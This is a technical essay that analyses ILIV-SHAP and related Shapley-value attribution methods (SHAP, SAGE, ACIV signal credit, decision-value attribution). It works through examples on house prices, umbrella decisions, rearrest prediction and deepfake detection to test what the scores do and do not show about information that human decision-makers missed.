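The umbrella decision is different, because a change in the payoffs can change the best choice. A prediction of rain was worth 3.64 points when carrying an umbrella on a dry day lost 50 points, and nothing when it lost 80. The average of those two payoff functions has a loss of 65, so taking the umbrella is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 39.4%. On days when the person leaves it at home and the model predicts rain, the chance is 40%. Taking it then gains 40 points on average and loses 39, for a net gain of 1 point in 16/44 of the cases. The prediction is therefore worth 0.36 under the average payoff function, whereas the average of its two original values is 1.82. With one feature and *v*(∅) set to zero, these values are also the feature's scores.

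Guo and colleagues point out that one can turn any decision problem into an equivalent proper scoring rule, in which the person reports a belief and the rule selects the best choice given that belief. This restores linearity if the person faces two separate umbrella decisions. With a report of 40%, they take the umbrella in one and leave it in the other, for an average value of 1.82. It doesn't restore linearity for someone who must make one choice for both.

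In the house-price study, the researchers calculated ACIV using squared error and percentage error, which is not a proper scoring rule. The best guess generally differs between the two, so averaging their scores may not give the scores for a mixture of the two.

### Consistency

Alongside the axioms, people often mention another property of SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds more to the output in every coalition, the feature's score must not fall. In the February 2025 first version of their paper, Guo and colleagues asserted that ILIV-SHAP has this property too, with ILIV in place of the model's output. In the May 2025 version, they spelled this out for two models, *f* and *f*′. If a feature adds at least as much to the information value in *f*′ as in *f* for every coalition, its score in *f*′ is at least as high.

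This is true because all the weights in the Shapley formula are positive. But a feature's score can still fall when the model relies on it more. Suppose again that the state is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and that the person makes the same guess for every house. When both features equal 1, a model that predicts *x*₁ + *x*₂ gives each an ILIV-SHAP score of 2. If the model instead predicts 10*x*₁ + *x*₂, the SHAP score of *x*₁ rises from 1 to 10, but its ILIV-SHAP score falls from 2 to about 1.3. The new predictions contain hardly any information about *x*₂, so they are less useful and there is less credit to divide between the features.

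The consistency statement does not apply to this comparison because it requires the feature to add at least as much information value in every coalition. The value *x*₁ adds falls from 3 to 1.42 when it joins first but rises from 1 to 1.19 when it joins second. Changes to a model often produce such a mix of increases and decreases.

### Does each added feature raise the value?

Guo and colleagues remark that the value is expected not to decrease as features join the coalition. Part of this can be proved. The benchmark chooses the best response to the actual prediction, so replacing that prediction with a coalition prediction can't improve the decisions. The last feature to join therefore never lowers the value, and the sum of the scores is never negative.

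Features that join earlier can lower the coalition's value. In the case with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, the model predicts 0. Among cases with that prediction, the person's mean squared error is 0.5, so the prediction is worth 0.5. The empty coalition is also worth 0.5, because the average prediction happens to be exactly right. Adding either feature moves the coalition prediction away from 0 and lowers the value to −0.5. Adding the other moves the prediction back to 0 and the value back to 0.5. Each feature therefore lowers the value by 1 if it joins first and raises it by 1 if it joins second, so both score 0.

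A chart showing zero for both features would suggest that there was nothing to learn from the prediction, although it is worth half a point. Setting *v*(∅) to zero fixes this too, and gives each feature 0.25. Each feature's ILIV-SHAP score in this example is its SHAP score multiplied by the sum of all the SHAP scores, so both features score zero whenever the model predicts the average. A feature scores below zero if its SHAP score and the sum have opposite signs. For example, with *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = −1, the ILIV-SHAP scores are 6 and −2.

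Adding *x*₁ to the empty coalition lowers the value in about 35% of cases. Still, the remark holds on average in this example, where the mean squared error is 2 with no features known, 1 with one and 0 with both. It also holds on average for any model whose predictions the benchmark can use unchanged, if payoffs depend on squared error. A coalition's average error is then the variance in the predictions that its features leave unexplained, and knowing another feature can't increase that variance.

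Even the average can fall if the predictions need more interpretation. Suppose *x*₁ is −1 or 1 and *x*₂ is −1, 0 or 1, with all six combinations equally likely. The state equals *x*₁ when *x*₂ is 0, and is 0 otherwise. The model predicts *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the person always guesses 0. The benchmark maps a prediction of 1 to a state of 1, −1 to −1, and anything else to 0. This mapping is always right for the full prediction but wrong for many of the coalition predictions. The benchmark's average squared error is 1/3 with no features known, 2/3 with only *x*₁, 1 with only *x*₂, and 0 with both. This model is strange, and most real ones probably cause less trouble, but the example shows that "expected" can't mean "guaranteed on average".

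### What uniqueness leaves open

Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which *v* to use. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) stresses that each choice leads to a different set of Shapley values. The scores of 2 and 2 satisfy the axioms for one choice, and 0.75 and 0.75 satisfy them for another.

In a footnote to the ICLR version, Guo and colleagues concede that SHAP's foundational problems remain, and cite Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*. Huang and Marques-Silva show that SHAP can give a relevant feature a score of zero and can give the largest score to an irrelevant one. This is their main objection, and it depends on how they define relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the model's prediction, whatever values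 the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed without making it insufficient.

Their simplest example is a model with two yes-or-no features, where all four combinations are equally likely. It outputs 1 whenever the first feature is "yes". When the first is "no", it outputs 1.5 if the second is "yes" and −0.5 if it is "no". For a case with two yeses, the coalition predictions are 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with the first feature, 1.25 with the second and 1 with both. The first feature raises the prediction by 0.25 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added second. SHAP averages the two, so the first feature scores 0, even though it alone guarantees the output of 1. The second feature scores 0.25, although it is irrelevant in this case.

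ILIV-SHAP gives the right scores in this case. Suppose that the model's output equals the state, that payoffs depend on squared error, and that the benchmark treats every coalition prediction as correct. An error of 0.25 is then equally bad in either direction, so the second feature never changes the value and scores zero. The first scores 1/16.

But the objection still applies to other models. One such model has three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if the first or third is "yes". If both are "no", it outputs 5 when the second is "yes" and −3 when it is "no". When all three are "yes", either the first or the third feature alone guarantees the output, and the second is irrelevant. Every coalition prediction is 1, except that the second feature alone gives 2. The table shows the scores for these two models and for a three-feature example from Létoffé and colleagues, under the same assumptions.

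| Model | Feature | Relevant? | SHAP | ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | First | Yes | 0 | 0.06 |
| | Second | No | 0.25 | 0 |
| Three features (Létoffé and colleagues) | First | Yes | 0 | 0.26 |
| | Second | No | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| | Third | No | −0.50 | 0.01 |
| Three features (outputs 1, 5 and −3) | First | Yes | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| | Second | No | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| | Third | Yes | −0.17 | 0.17 |

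In the last model, the irrelevant feature has the largest score in size under both methods.

One reply to the critics is that relevance and SHAP scores measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) reject this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* because they can't see what a score could mean if it is zero for the only feature that matters. The reply still seems mostly right, because SHAP divides up the difference between the prediction and the average. In the two-feature model, the first feature raises the prediction in one order and lowers it by as much in the other, so its contributions cancel out. The critics have a stronger case about how people will read the score. Someone who sees a zero on a chart will probably conclude that they can ignore the feature, even though changing it is the only way to change the output in that model.

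Another reply is that the examples are contrived. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that a single counterexample is enough to show a theory is unsound, but they also checked two published decision trees. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, some irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible input combinations. In a tree for judging whether fruit is ripe, this happened for 82 of 486. These counts include every combination, however unlikely, so they don't show how often real patients would be affected.

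Others defend SHAP on practical grounds. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who cite its wide use and the discoveries it has contributed to. They respond that popularity can't establish rigor. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post on the Mindful Modeler blog, describes rejecting such methods because nobody has perfectly defined what they measure as "explainability perfectionism". It accepts many of the criticisms, mainly as guidance for future research. This is a reasonable case for using imperfect tools, but it doesn't help users identify which scores to distrust.

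The critics propose a different *v*, which is 1 if a coalition guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score zero. Létoffé and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets and report "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. The average overlap in top-ranked features, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits. Guo and colleagues couldn't adopt this *v* unchanged, because it doesn't use the true sale price or the person's guess.

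## Do the scores pick out what people did not already know?

On their lab's website, Guo and colleagues say that ILIV-SHAP "highlights human-complementing information". In the first version of their paper, they say more specifically that if a feature has a relatively large score, the model is getting information from it (or from equivalent features) that the human decisions lack. In the house-price experiment, participants read in a note under the chart that the model got a significant amount of human-complementary information from the highlighted features. Most people would probably take that to mean that the highlighted features were facts they had missed.

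ILIV-SHAP scores do not list the facts that people missed, although such a list would be useful. *ComplLLM* (2026), from the same research group, points out that a clinician working with a model often needs to know which facts about the patient conflict with the existing recommendations, not just how the model reached its output. Two calculations from the published definition show why the scores do not provide this list. Guo and colleagues do not report these calculations.

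### Features that the model treats alike

The calculation doesn't test whether people's decisions vary with a particular feature, because the features and the human decisions enter the value function in different places. For each prediction, a curve gives the value of acting on any other number as if the model had predicted it. One can draw this curve from a record of predictions, human decisions and outcomes, without the features. The features only determine the coalition predictions, which are the points where one reads the curve.

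If two features always lead to the same coalition predictions, the symmetry axiom requires them to get the same score, even if people make full use of one and ignore the other.

Suppose that a house's price, compared with the average, is the sum of three independent amounts, for its size, its materials and its view. Each amount has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model predicts the sum of the first two and has no data on the view. People give the best estimate they can from what they know. For a house whose size and materials each add 1, the model predicts 2. With minus the squared error as the payoff, the results are:

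| What people know | Value of the prediction | Score for size | Score for materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Size | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Size and view | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Materials and view | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People who know the size and the view but not the materials get the same scores as people who know the materials and the view but not the size, because both groups' estimates relate to the predictions and prices in exactly the same way.

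People who know only the size also get the same scores as people who know nothing, because knowing the size lowers both the chart's starting value and the prediction's value by 2.5 points. Setting *v*(∅) to zero would lower both features' scores equally.

The group's earlier paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), divides credit among the signals themselves, so a signal that people have already used can get none.

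### How the human baseline rescales the scores

Exact ties are rare in real models. But even when features differ, there is a common situation in which the human baseline has no effect on their order. Suppose the payoff is minus the squared error and the benchmark's best estimate is a weighted sum of the prediction and the human decision:

$$\mathbb{E}[\omega \mid f(X)=z,\,D=d] = c + a\,z + b\,d$$

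This is exactly true if the state, the prediction and the decision are jointly normal, as they are in the example. The weight *a* is how far the estimate moves when the prediction rises by one and the human decision stays the same. It is 1 in the first two rows of the table, 2/3 in the next two and 0 in the last.

Consider the cases where the model predicts *f*(*x*). In these cases, the state equals *c* + *a f*(*x*) + *bD* + ε, where the error ε averages zero for every human decision. If the benchmark receives a coalition prediction instead, its estimate is *c* + *a g*ₛ(*x*) + *bD*, which misses the state by *a*(*g*ₛ(*x*) − *f*(*x*)) − ε. When we square this and take the average, the cross term disappears because ε averages zero. The average of ε² is the same for every coalition, and so is the payoff from the human decisions alone. Collecting these into a constant *K* gives

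$$v(S) = K - a^2\bigl(g_S(x) - f(x)\bigr)^2$$

The gap is zero for the full coalition, so *K* is the value of the actual prediction. The human baseline affects only *K* and *a*. *K* cancels out when one coalition's value is subtracted from another's, and *a*² scales every score equally. Better-informed people can therefore shrink all the scores, even to zero, but can't change the scores' order, signs or ratios.

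If the model is also additive, meaning that it sums a separate effect for each feature, and the features are independent, the scores take a very simple form. Let *s*ᵢ be the SHAP score of feature *i* and let *T* be the sum of all the SHAP scores, *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)]. Before *i* joins a coalition, the gap between the coalition prediction and the actual one is *R*, the sum of the SHAP scores of the features still missing, including *i*. Afterwards the gap is *R* − *s*ᵢ, so *i* has added

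$$a^2\bigl[R^2 - (R - s_i)^2\bigr] = a^2 s_i\,(2R - s_i)$$

Each of the other features comes after *i* in half of the orders. *R* therefore averages *s*ᵢ + (*T* − *s*ᵢ)/2, and 2*R* − *s*ᵢ averages *T*. The result is

$$\phi_i^{\text{ILIV}} = a^2\, s_i\,\bigl(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\bigr)$$

An ILIV-SHAP chart is then just a SHAP chart with every bar multiplied by the same number, which is negative when the prediction is below average.

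This suggests a different reading of one of Guo and colleagues' demonstrations. They trained a model to predict whether police would rearrest a defendant within two years, and used laypeople's probability estimates as the human baseline. A large number of prior charges usually had a positive SHAP score, but its ILIV-SHAP scores were positive in some cases and negative in others. They concluded that one can't infer a feature's effect on information value from the feature's value and SHAP score.

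The formula gives the same spread of scores whatever people know. If a long record adds 0.1 to a prediction, its ILIV-SHAP score is 0.03*a*² when the prediction is 0.3 above average and −0.03*a*² when it is 0.3 below.

In the first version of the paper, which used an earlier definition of ILIV, Guo and colleagues inferred from a similar plot that, on average, age told people nothing they didn't already know. Younger defendants tended to get higher predictions, but age had no such association with information value. That inference wouldn't be safe with the current definition, because the formula makes a feature's average score at a given value *a*² times the square of its SHAP score there. The youngest and oldest defendants could both have high scores and those in between scores near zero, which would leave little overall trend even if people had ignored age completely.

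Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, derive a similar squared quantity in a setting where it does measure what is new to the person. An algorithm sees many independent yes-or-no features and can show someone only a few. If the person tries to estimate all the features and takes what they see at face value, the best ones to show have the largest squared distance from what one would expect. In their main model, the person sees only the highlighted features, so a surprising feature is always new to them. The participants in Ames, by contrast, had all six features in front of them before they guessed.

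Screenshots from the Ames study allow a rough check of the formula, because the interface listed the features in order of their ILIV-SHAP scores and printed the SHAP scores beside them. For the house with a prediction of $134,900, the orders are:

| Position | Order from the formula | Order in the interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fireplaces | Feature Y |
| 2 | Year built | Fireplaces |
| 3 | Feature Y | Year built |
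| 4 | Garage | Garage |
| 5 | Living area | Feature X |
| 6 | Feature X | Living area |

The formula comes close, but its conditions evidently don't hold exactly, which is unsurprising because the features are correlated. All six features use the same curve, so Feature Y must rank first because of the coalition predictions it leads to. The fact that people couldn't tell what Feature Y was doesn't explain its rank, since Feature X, which the researchers disguised in the same way, is second from the bottom.

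### When the baseline can change the order

The rescaling result extends to benchmarks where *a* depends on the human decision, for example because the model gets more weight when the person's guess is low. The value function then contains the average of *a*² over the cases with this prediction. The scale therefore varies from one prediction to another, but the order within each chart still doesn't depend on the human baseline.

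The order can depend on the human guess if the benchmark's estimate is not a straight-line function of the prediction. For example, the benchmark might discount predictions very far from the human guess because they are usually mistakes. Moving a coalition prediction from $300,000 to $250,000 might then make no difference, while moving it from $200,000 to $150,000 matters a lot. Where the estimate stops changing would depend on the human guess.

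Threshold payoffs are a more ordinary exception. In the umbrella decision, it rains on 40% of days. A model forecasts a 50% chance of rain, and it rains on half of the days with that forecast. The humidity adds 30 percentage points to the average forecast of 40%, and the wind subtracts 20. The coalition prediction is therefore 70% with the humidity alone and 20% with the wind alone.

If the person's decisions contain no information, the benchmark takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above one third. It should take one at 50%, and would also take one at 70%. At 20% it would leave the umbrella at home, which lowers its average payoff by 25 points. Humidity scores 12.5 and wind scores −12.5.

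Now suppose the person is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. When they leave the umbrella at home, the benchmark takes one only if the forecast is above two thirds. At 50% or 20%, it also leaves the umbrella at home. At 70%, it takes an umbrella every time the person left theirs, although 80% of those days are dry. This happens half the time and loses an average of 20 points when it does, so the humidity now scores −5 and the wind scores 5.

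The human baseline reversed the order here, but the reversal doesn't show which feature the person overlooked. The example never specified whether the person had noticed the humidity or the wind, and anyone whose decisions related to the forecasts and the weather in the same way would get the same scores. The same kind of jump can occur in other methods that score a final choice. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026), for example, attributes the value of the decision that a prediction model and an optimizer reach together.

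When the model isn't additive or the features are correlated, ILIV-SHAP can differ from SHAP in more than scale, as it did in the critics' two-feature model. But the derivation of *v*(*S*) still applies, because it didn't assume an additive model. If the benchmark gave the prediction a weight of one half because people already knew a good deal, the ILIV-SHAP scores in that model would shrink from 1/16 and 0 to 1/64 and 0. The first feature would still have the only nonzero score, even if it was the only thing people had looked at.

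### Explaining the prediction's value

ILIV-SHAP can be defended as an explanation of the prediction's value, not of each feature's value to the person. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the prediction's total ILIV to see whether it could improve a decision. That total depends heavily on the human baseline and falls from 4 to 0 in the first table as people know more. The feature scores then show which inputs bring the coalition prediction closer to the prediction that has this value. That is sensible to explain, but it isn't what someone would expect from a chart of "human-complementary information".

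The baseline also had some effect on which features were highlighted in the house-price study. The researchers highlighted a feature if its score was above a fixed threshold of 7.5 × 10⁸ squared dollars. Under the simple formula, a feature with a SHAP score of $20,000 in a prediction $50,000 above average has a score of *a*² × 10⁹, which passes the threshold if *a* is above 0.87. If people knew enough to bring *a* down to 0.8, the feature would no longer be highlighted. But every other feature's score would shrink by the same proportion, so better-informed people would see fewer highlights while the top-scoring feature stayed the same.

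The threshold also depends on how unusual the prediction is. With *a* = 1, the chart highlights the same $20,000 feature only if the prediction is more than $37,500 above the average. For a house near the average, the chart wouldn't highlight a fact worth $20,000 even if everyone had missed it.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues measure the complementary value of whole explanations. For chest X-rays, they tested SHAP, LIME (another way of scoring features) and two methods that show similar cases. None of the four added much on its own. For spotting fake hotel reviews, heatmaps of important words and examples of similar reviews did better, supplying roughly 26% to 39% of the value available beyond the human decisions.

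The same test would show whether ILIV-SHAP highlights contain information about the price that people's guesses lack, but it wouldn't show that people had missed the highlighted facts. Under the simple formula, a highlight tends to appear when a prediction is far from the average, so its presence alone could help the benchmark predict the price.

### Other people's decisions and private knowledge

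The baseline is also an average over many people and many houses. In the house-price study, the human decisions came from a separate, earlier group of participants. A participant who guessed $160,000 would see the same chart as one who guessed $135,000, even though the prediction of $134,900 would surprise only the first.

An average over everyone can hide large differences. In the example where people know the size and the view, the prediction of 2 is worth 1.78 to the benchmark if the person's estimate is 0, but only 0.44 if it is 2. The average, 1.17, is too low for the first person and too high for the second. A small new house and a large old one can also have the same prediction. If people judge new houses well and old ones badly, the average hides that too.

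Using the person's own decision would correct the total. It wouldn't correct the feature scores in the linear case, because it moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Both people would still get scores of 0.89 and 0.89.

Low complementary value also doesn't prove that people used a feature. They may have equivalent private information, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a visitor can tell roughly how old a house is from its wiring and windows.

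The distinction matters more for conclusions about how people think than for choosing what to show them, since people with equivalent information don't need the feature anyway. In another demonstration, Guo and colleagues analyzed data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. Knowing whether a video showed someone with dark skin added less to the human decisions than to the AI's predictions. The researchers took this as a sign that people used this information more than the AI did, but participants might have been reacting to something associated with skin tone, such as the lighting.

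*Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests a partial check for private knowledge. Researchers can compare the benchmark's payoff when it uses only the model's features with its payoff when it also uses the human decisions. If the decisions raise the payoff, people know something that the features don't contain. That could be the view from the house or something the seller said, but the comparison doesn't show which.

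## What other forms of value can Shapley credit divide?

ILIV-SHAP credits features for reproducing a prediction, so its scores can't show what people missed. But the Shapley formula works with any players and any value function. In *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) count this freedom as an advantage, but they also blame it for definitions multiplying with each new application.

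Three alternatives are especially close to ILIV-SHAP. The first divides the value of evidence and is the only one that starts from what people decided. The second divides the accuracy of a model, and the third divides the payoff of a decision.

### Credit for the evidence

In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline, Wu and Hullman treat pieces of evidence, or signals, as the players. A coalition is a set of signals, and its value is its ACIV, the amount the benchmark gains from having those signals as well as the human decisions.

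In the earlier example, a house's price is *x*₁ + *x*₂, the person knows only *x*₁, and the payoff is minus the squared error. The person's estimates have an average squared error of 1. Giving the benchmark *x*₁ doesn't reduce this error, because the estimate already reveals *x*₁. Giving it *x*₂ removes the error completely, whether or not it also has *x*₁. So *x*₁ scores 0 and *x*₂ scores 1, whereas ILIV-SHAP gave both features 2 for a house with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1. The empty coalition has a value of 0 here, so the scores add up to the value of all the evidence without an intercept.

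In the example with size, materials and view, this method also distinguishes the two groups that ILIV-SHAP treated alike. Size scores 0 and materials score 1 for people who know the size and the view, and these scores are reversed for people who know the materials and the view.

A positive score still doesn't prove that people missed something. Suppose the person knows both features but gives the second only half the weight it deserves, so their estimate is *x*₁ + *x*₂/2. The benchmark's best prediction from this number alone has an average squared error of 0.2, because the number doesn't show how much came from each feature. With either feature added, the other can be calculated from the person's estimate, and the benchmark predicts the price exactly. Each feature therefore scores 0.1, although the person used *x*₁ perfectly and underused *x*₂. The score for *x*₁ reflects its usefulness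 in interpreting the person's estimate. A score of zero is easier to interpret, because it means that the signal adds nothing to the human decisions in any combination with the others.

### Signals that work only together

Using the Shapley value, and not just each signal's ACIV, matters because some signals are useful only in combination. In the earlier example, known as XOR ("exclusive or"), the state depends on whether two coin flips match. Suppose the payoff is the Brier score and the human decisions contain no information. With no flips or only one, the benchmark assigns a 50% probability to a match and scores 0.75. With both, it assigns 100% to the correct answer and scores 1.

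Testing each flip alone would give both a value of 0. Removing one flip at a time from the full set would credit each with the full 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the flips can be added and gives each flip 0.125. If the person had already seen one flip and their decisions revealed it, that flip would score 0 and the other 0.25.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the value of every coalition of signals. There are 128 coalitions for seven signals and more than a billion for 30. Guo and colleagues offer a faster greedy algorithm. It starts with the human decisions, finds the signal that adds the most to them, and records the gain as that signal's score. It then finds the signal that adds the most to the human decisions and the chosen signal together, and continues until no signals are left. This takes only 28 comparisons for seven signals.

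Guo and colleagues state that this algorithm ranks signals in the same order as the Shapley value if the signals are submodular, meaning that a signal never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. XOR breaks this assumption because the second flip adds more than the first. The greedy algorithm would give one flip 0 and the other 0.25, and which flip gets which value would depend only on how the algorithm breaks the tie. Guo and colleagues report that they saw no signals that combine this way in the real decision tasks they studied.

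But submodularity isn't enough to guarantee the same order. Suppose people's guesses contain no information, a house's age and its year of construction provide the same information, worth 10 points, and the garage adds a separate 4 points:

| Signal | Shapley value | Greedy score |
|---|---|---|
| Year built | 5 | 10 |
| Age | 5 | 0 |
| Garage | 4 | 4 |

These signals are submodular, yet the Shapley value ranks the age above the garage and the greedy algorithm ranks it below. If there is room to show people only two facts, the greedy order is better, because the year and the garage are worth 14 points together, while the year and the age are worth 10. Sarpong and Commey warn more generally, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, that the Shapley axioms don't ensure that the highest-scoring features make a good set.

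### What people missed in deepfake videos

Deepfakes are videos in which a neural network has swapped or altered someone's face. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed people short videos and asked how confident they were that each was real or fake. Participants then saw a model's estimate and could revise their answers. The researchers also labeled the videos by hand for seven features: graininess, blurriness, darkness, a flickering face, two people, a floating distraction, and a person with dark skin.

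Guo and colleagues used the Brier score to compare how much information people's answers and the model's predictions contained. They set the total at what the benchmark could gain from the seven labels, the model's predictions, and people's answers before and after seeing the predictions. People's first answers contained about 15% of this total, the model's predictions about 65%, and people's revised answers about 30%.

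The choice of videos may have helped the model. According to Groh and colleagues, it correctly classified 80% of the 50 videos they sampled at random, but only 65% of the full set of 4,000. Participants recruited through the website Prolific were right 66% of the time on the sampled videos. They recognized real videos about as well as the model (75% against 76%) but caught only 57% of the deepfakes, while the model caught 84%.

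The original analysis in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* divided the value among the seven labels. The flickering-face label had the highest score when the baseline was people's first answers, and the lowest when the baseline was the model's predictions. The model's predictions, unlike people's answers, already contained most of what a flicker reveals about a video. A designer could use this result, for example by telling people to watch for flickering.

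Seeing the predictions helped only a little. The flickering face added somewhat less to people's revised answers than to their first ones, but still far more than it added to the model's predictions. The other labels' values hardly changed. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied on the model without processing the information in its predictions. That is hard to reconcile with the 30%, because anyone who copied the predictions would have given answers as informative as the model's, and the flickering face would have added as little to those answers as it added to the model's predictions. It seems more likely that many participants barely used the predictions. In Groh and colleagues' data, recruited participants took a median of 22 seconds to give a first answer and 3 seconds to revise or keep it.

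Guo and colleagues describe the participants as 5,524 people from Prolific, which appears to be a mistake. Groh and colleagues report that number for a separate experiment, in which people who had found the website themselves picked the fake from a pair of videos without AI advice. The experiment with advice had 9,492 participants, 304 of them from Prolific. For the labels, the number of videos matters more than the number of participants, because each video's labels are the same for everyone who watches it. There are only about 50 videos, so the ranking of the flickering face could depend on a few of them.

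Scores that divide the value of the evidence no longer explain the model, because the model's prediction doesn't appear in the value function unless someone adds it as another signal. In the two-feature example, *x*₂ would score 1 even if the model ignored it. A participant in Ames couldn't use these scores to learn why the model predicted $134,900.

The scores are also averages over all cases, but that is easier to change. For a single house with features *x*, one can define

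$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(d^*(x_S,D),\omega) - u(d^*(D),\omega)\,\bigm|\,X=x\bigr]$$

This is the benchmark's gain from adding the features in *S*, measured on houses exactly like this one. If *x*₂ is 3 in the two-feature example, the person's estimate is wrong by 3, so *x*₂ scores 9 and *x*₁ still scores 0. An interface could use these scores to choose which facts to highlight, and show ordinary SHAP scores beside them to explain the prediction.

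### Credit for a model's accuracy

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) keeps the model's features as the players but replaces the prediction with the model's accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define a coalition's value as the reduction in the model's average loss when it uses the coalition prediction in place of its average prediction:

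$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(g_\varnothing,\omega)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(g_S(X),\omega)\bigr]$$

The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. In the two-feature example, each feature lowers the average squared error by 1 whenever it joins, so each scores 1. These scores don't depend on what the person knew.

Unlike SHAP, SAGE uses the true outcomes, so it can reveal a feature that has stopped helping. Covert and colleagues trained a model on a bank's marketing records and then added one to the month in the test data, as a coding error might. The month's SAGE value was much lower on the altered data than on the correct data.

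They also trained new models on thousands of subsets of features and checked whether the total SAGE value of a subset predicted how well its model performed. The correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for three datasets, 0.86 for genetic data on breast cancer, and 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. SAGE had the highest correlation on three of the five datasets, but a much simpler method, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the increase in loss, came within about 0.003 of SAGE's correlation on all five.

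With conditional averaging, SAGE, like SHAP, can give credit to features the model doesn't use. In the earlier example of a model that predicts prices from living area alone, the garage gets 18% of the SAGE credit if the predictions are correct. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that SAGE therefore doesn't measure what a feature contributes to a model's predictive power. Covert and colleagues think that crediting unused features is sometimes desirable. Their practical algorithm uses marginal averaging, which would give the garage no credit.

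SAGE and the Shapley values of ACIV are closely related. Covert and colleagues define a model-independent version of SAGE's value function, which measures how much the best possible model could reduce the loss using only the features in *S*. If the payoff is minus the loss, this is *R*(*S*) − *R*(∅), the information value of those features. The ACIV version differs only in that the benchmark has the human decisions from the start. If those decisions contain no information, the two sets of scores are identical. Covert and colleagues show that ordinary SAGE gives the same scores as the model-independent version if the model is optimal and the loss is squared error or a strictly proper scoring rule.

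SAGE is also related to ILIV-SHAP. SAGE values are averages of scores for individual cases, which divide the reduction in loss for each case. For the house with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, the squared error falls from 4 to 1 and then to 0 as the features join, so both features score 2, just as they did under ILIV-SHAP. This isn't a coincidence. Suppose that the model gives the best estimate possible from its features, that the payoff is minus the squared error, and that the benchmark's estimate is a weighted sum in which the prediction has weight *a*. An ILIV-SHAP coalition then loses *a*² times the squared gap between its prediction and the model's. SAGE's average loss depends on the same squared gap, plus an error that is the same for every coalition. Averaging over all houses therefore gives

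$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_i^{\text{ILIV}}\bigr] = a^2\,\phi_i^{\text{SAGE}}$$

A developer might average ILIV-SHAP scores over thousands of houses to find out which features complement people's judgment. Under these conditions, the human baseline would affect only the scale of the averages, and they would rank the features the same way as SAGE, which doesn't use human decisions.

### Credit for the outcome of a decision

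Many predictions go to a program instead of a person. A battery operator, for instance, may use a model to forecast electricity prices and an optimizer to choose when to charge. In *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems*, Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith divide the value of the optimizer's decision among the features of the forecasting model. Write δ(*z*) for the decision that the optimizer makes when the prediction is *z*, and *y* for the outcome used to score it. A coalition's value is then

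$$v(S) = u\bigl(\delta(g_S(x)),\,y\bigr) - u\bigl(\delta(g_\varnothing),\,y\bigr)$$

The baseline is the decision the optimizer would make with the model's average prediction. The empty coalition therefore has a value of zero, and the scores add up to the value gained or lost by using the full prediction instead of the average.

The outcome *y* can be what really happened, which the paper calls post-DVA, or the model's own full prediction, which it calls pre-DVA. The earlier umbrella example with humidity and wind shows the difference. The model's forecast is a 50% chance of rain, and an optimizer would leave the umbrella at home only if it knew the wind alone, which gives a coalition prediction of 20%. The scores depend on how that one different decision turns out:

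| Outcome used for scoring | Effect of leaving the umbrella | Humidity | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rained (post-DVA) | −100 | 50 | −50 |
| It stayed dry (post-DVA) | +50 | −25 | 25 |
| 50% chance of rain (pre-DVA) | −25 | 12.5 | −12.5 |

Post-DVA gives humidity a good or a bad score depending on how that day happened to turn out, so it makes more sense as an average over many days. Pre-DVA can be calculated before the outcome is known, but it assumes that the model's forecast is right. ILIV-SHAP avoids both problems by averaging over what happened on past days with the same forecast. For someone whose decisions contain no information, its scores in this example were also 12.5 and −12.5.

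DVA doesn't account for what a person would have decided. Subtracting the human decision's payoff from every coalition's value wouldn't change this, because the difference in value between any two coalitions would stay the same.

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tested the method on battery storage in Southern California. They trained 25 versions of a model, each with different settings, to predict the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices from eight weather and calendar features. An optimizer then planned when the battery should buy and sell. On average, the plans based on the models' predictions earned $10.86 less per megawatt-hour than a plan based on the true prices.

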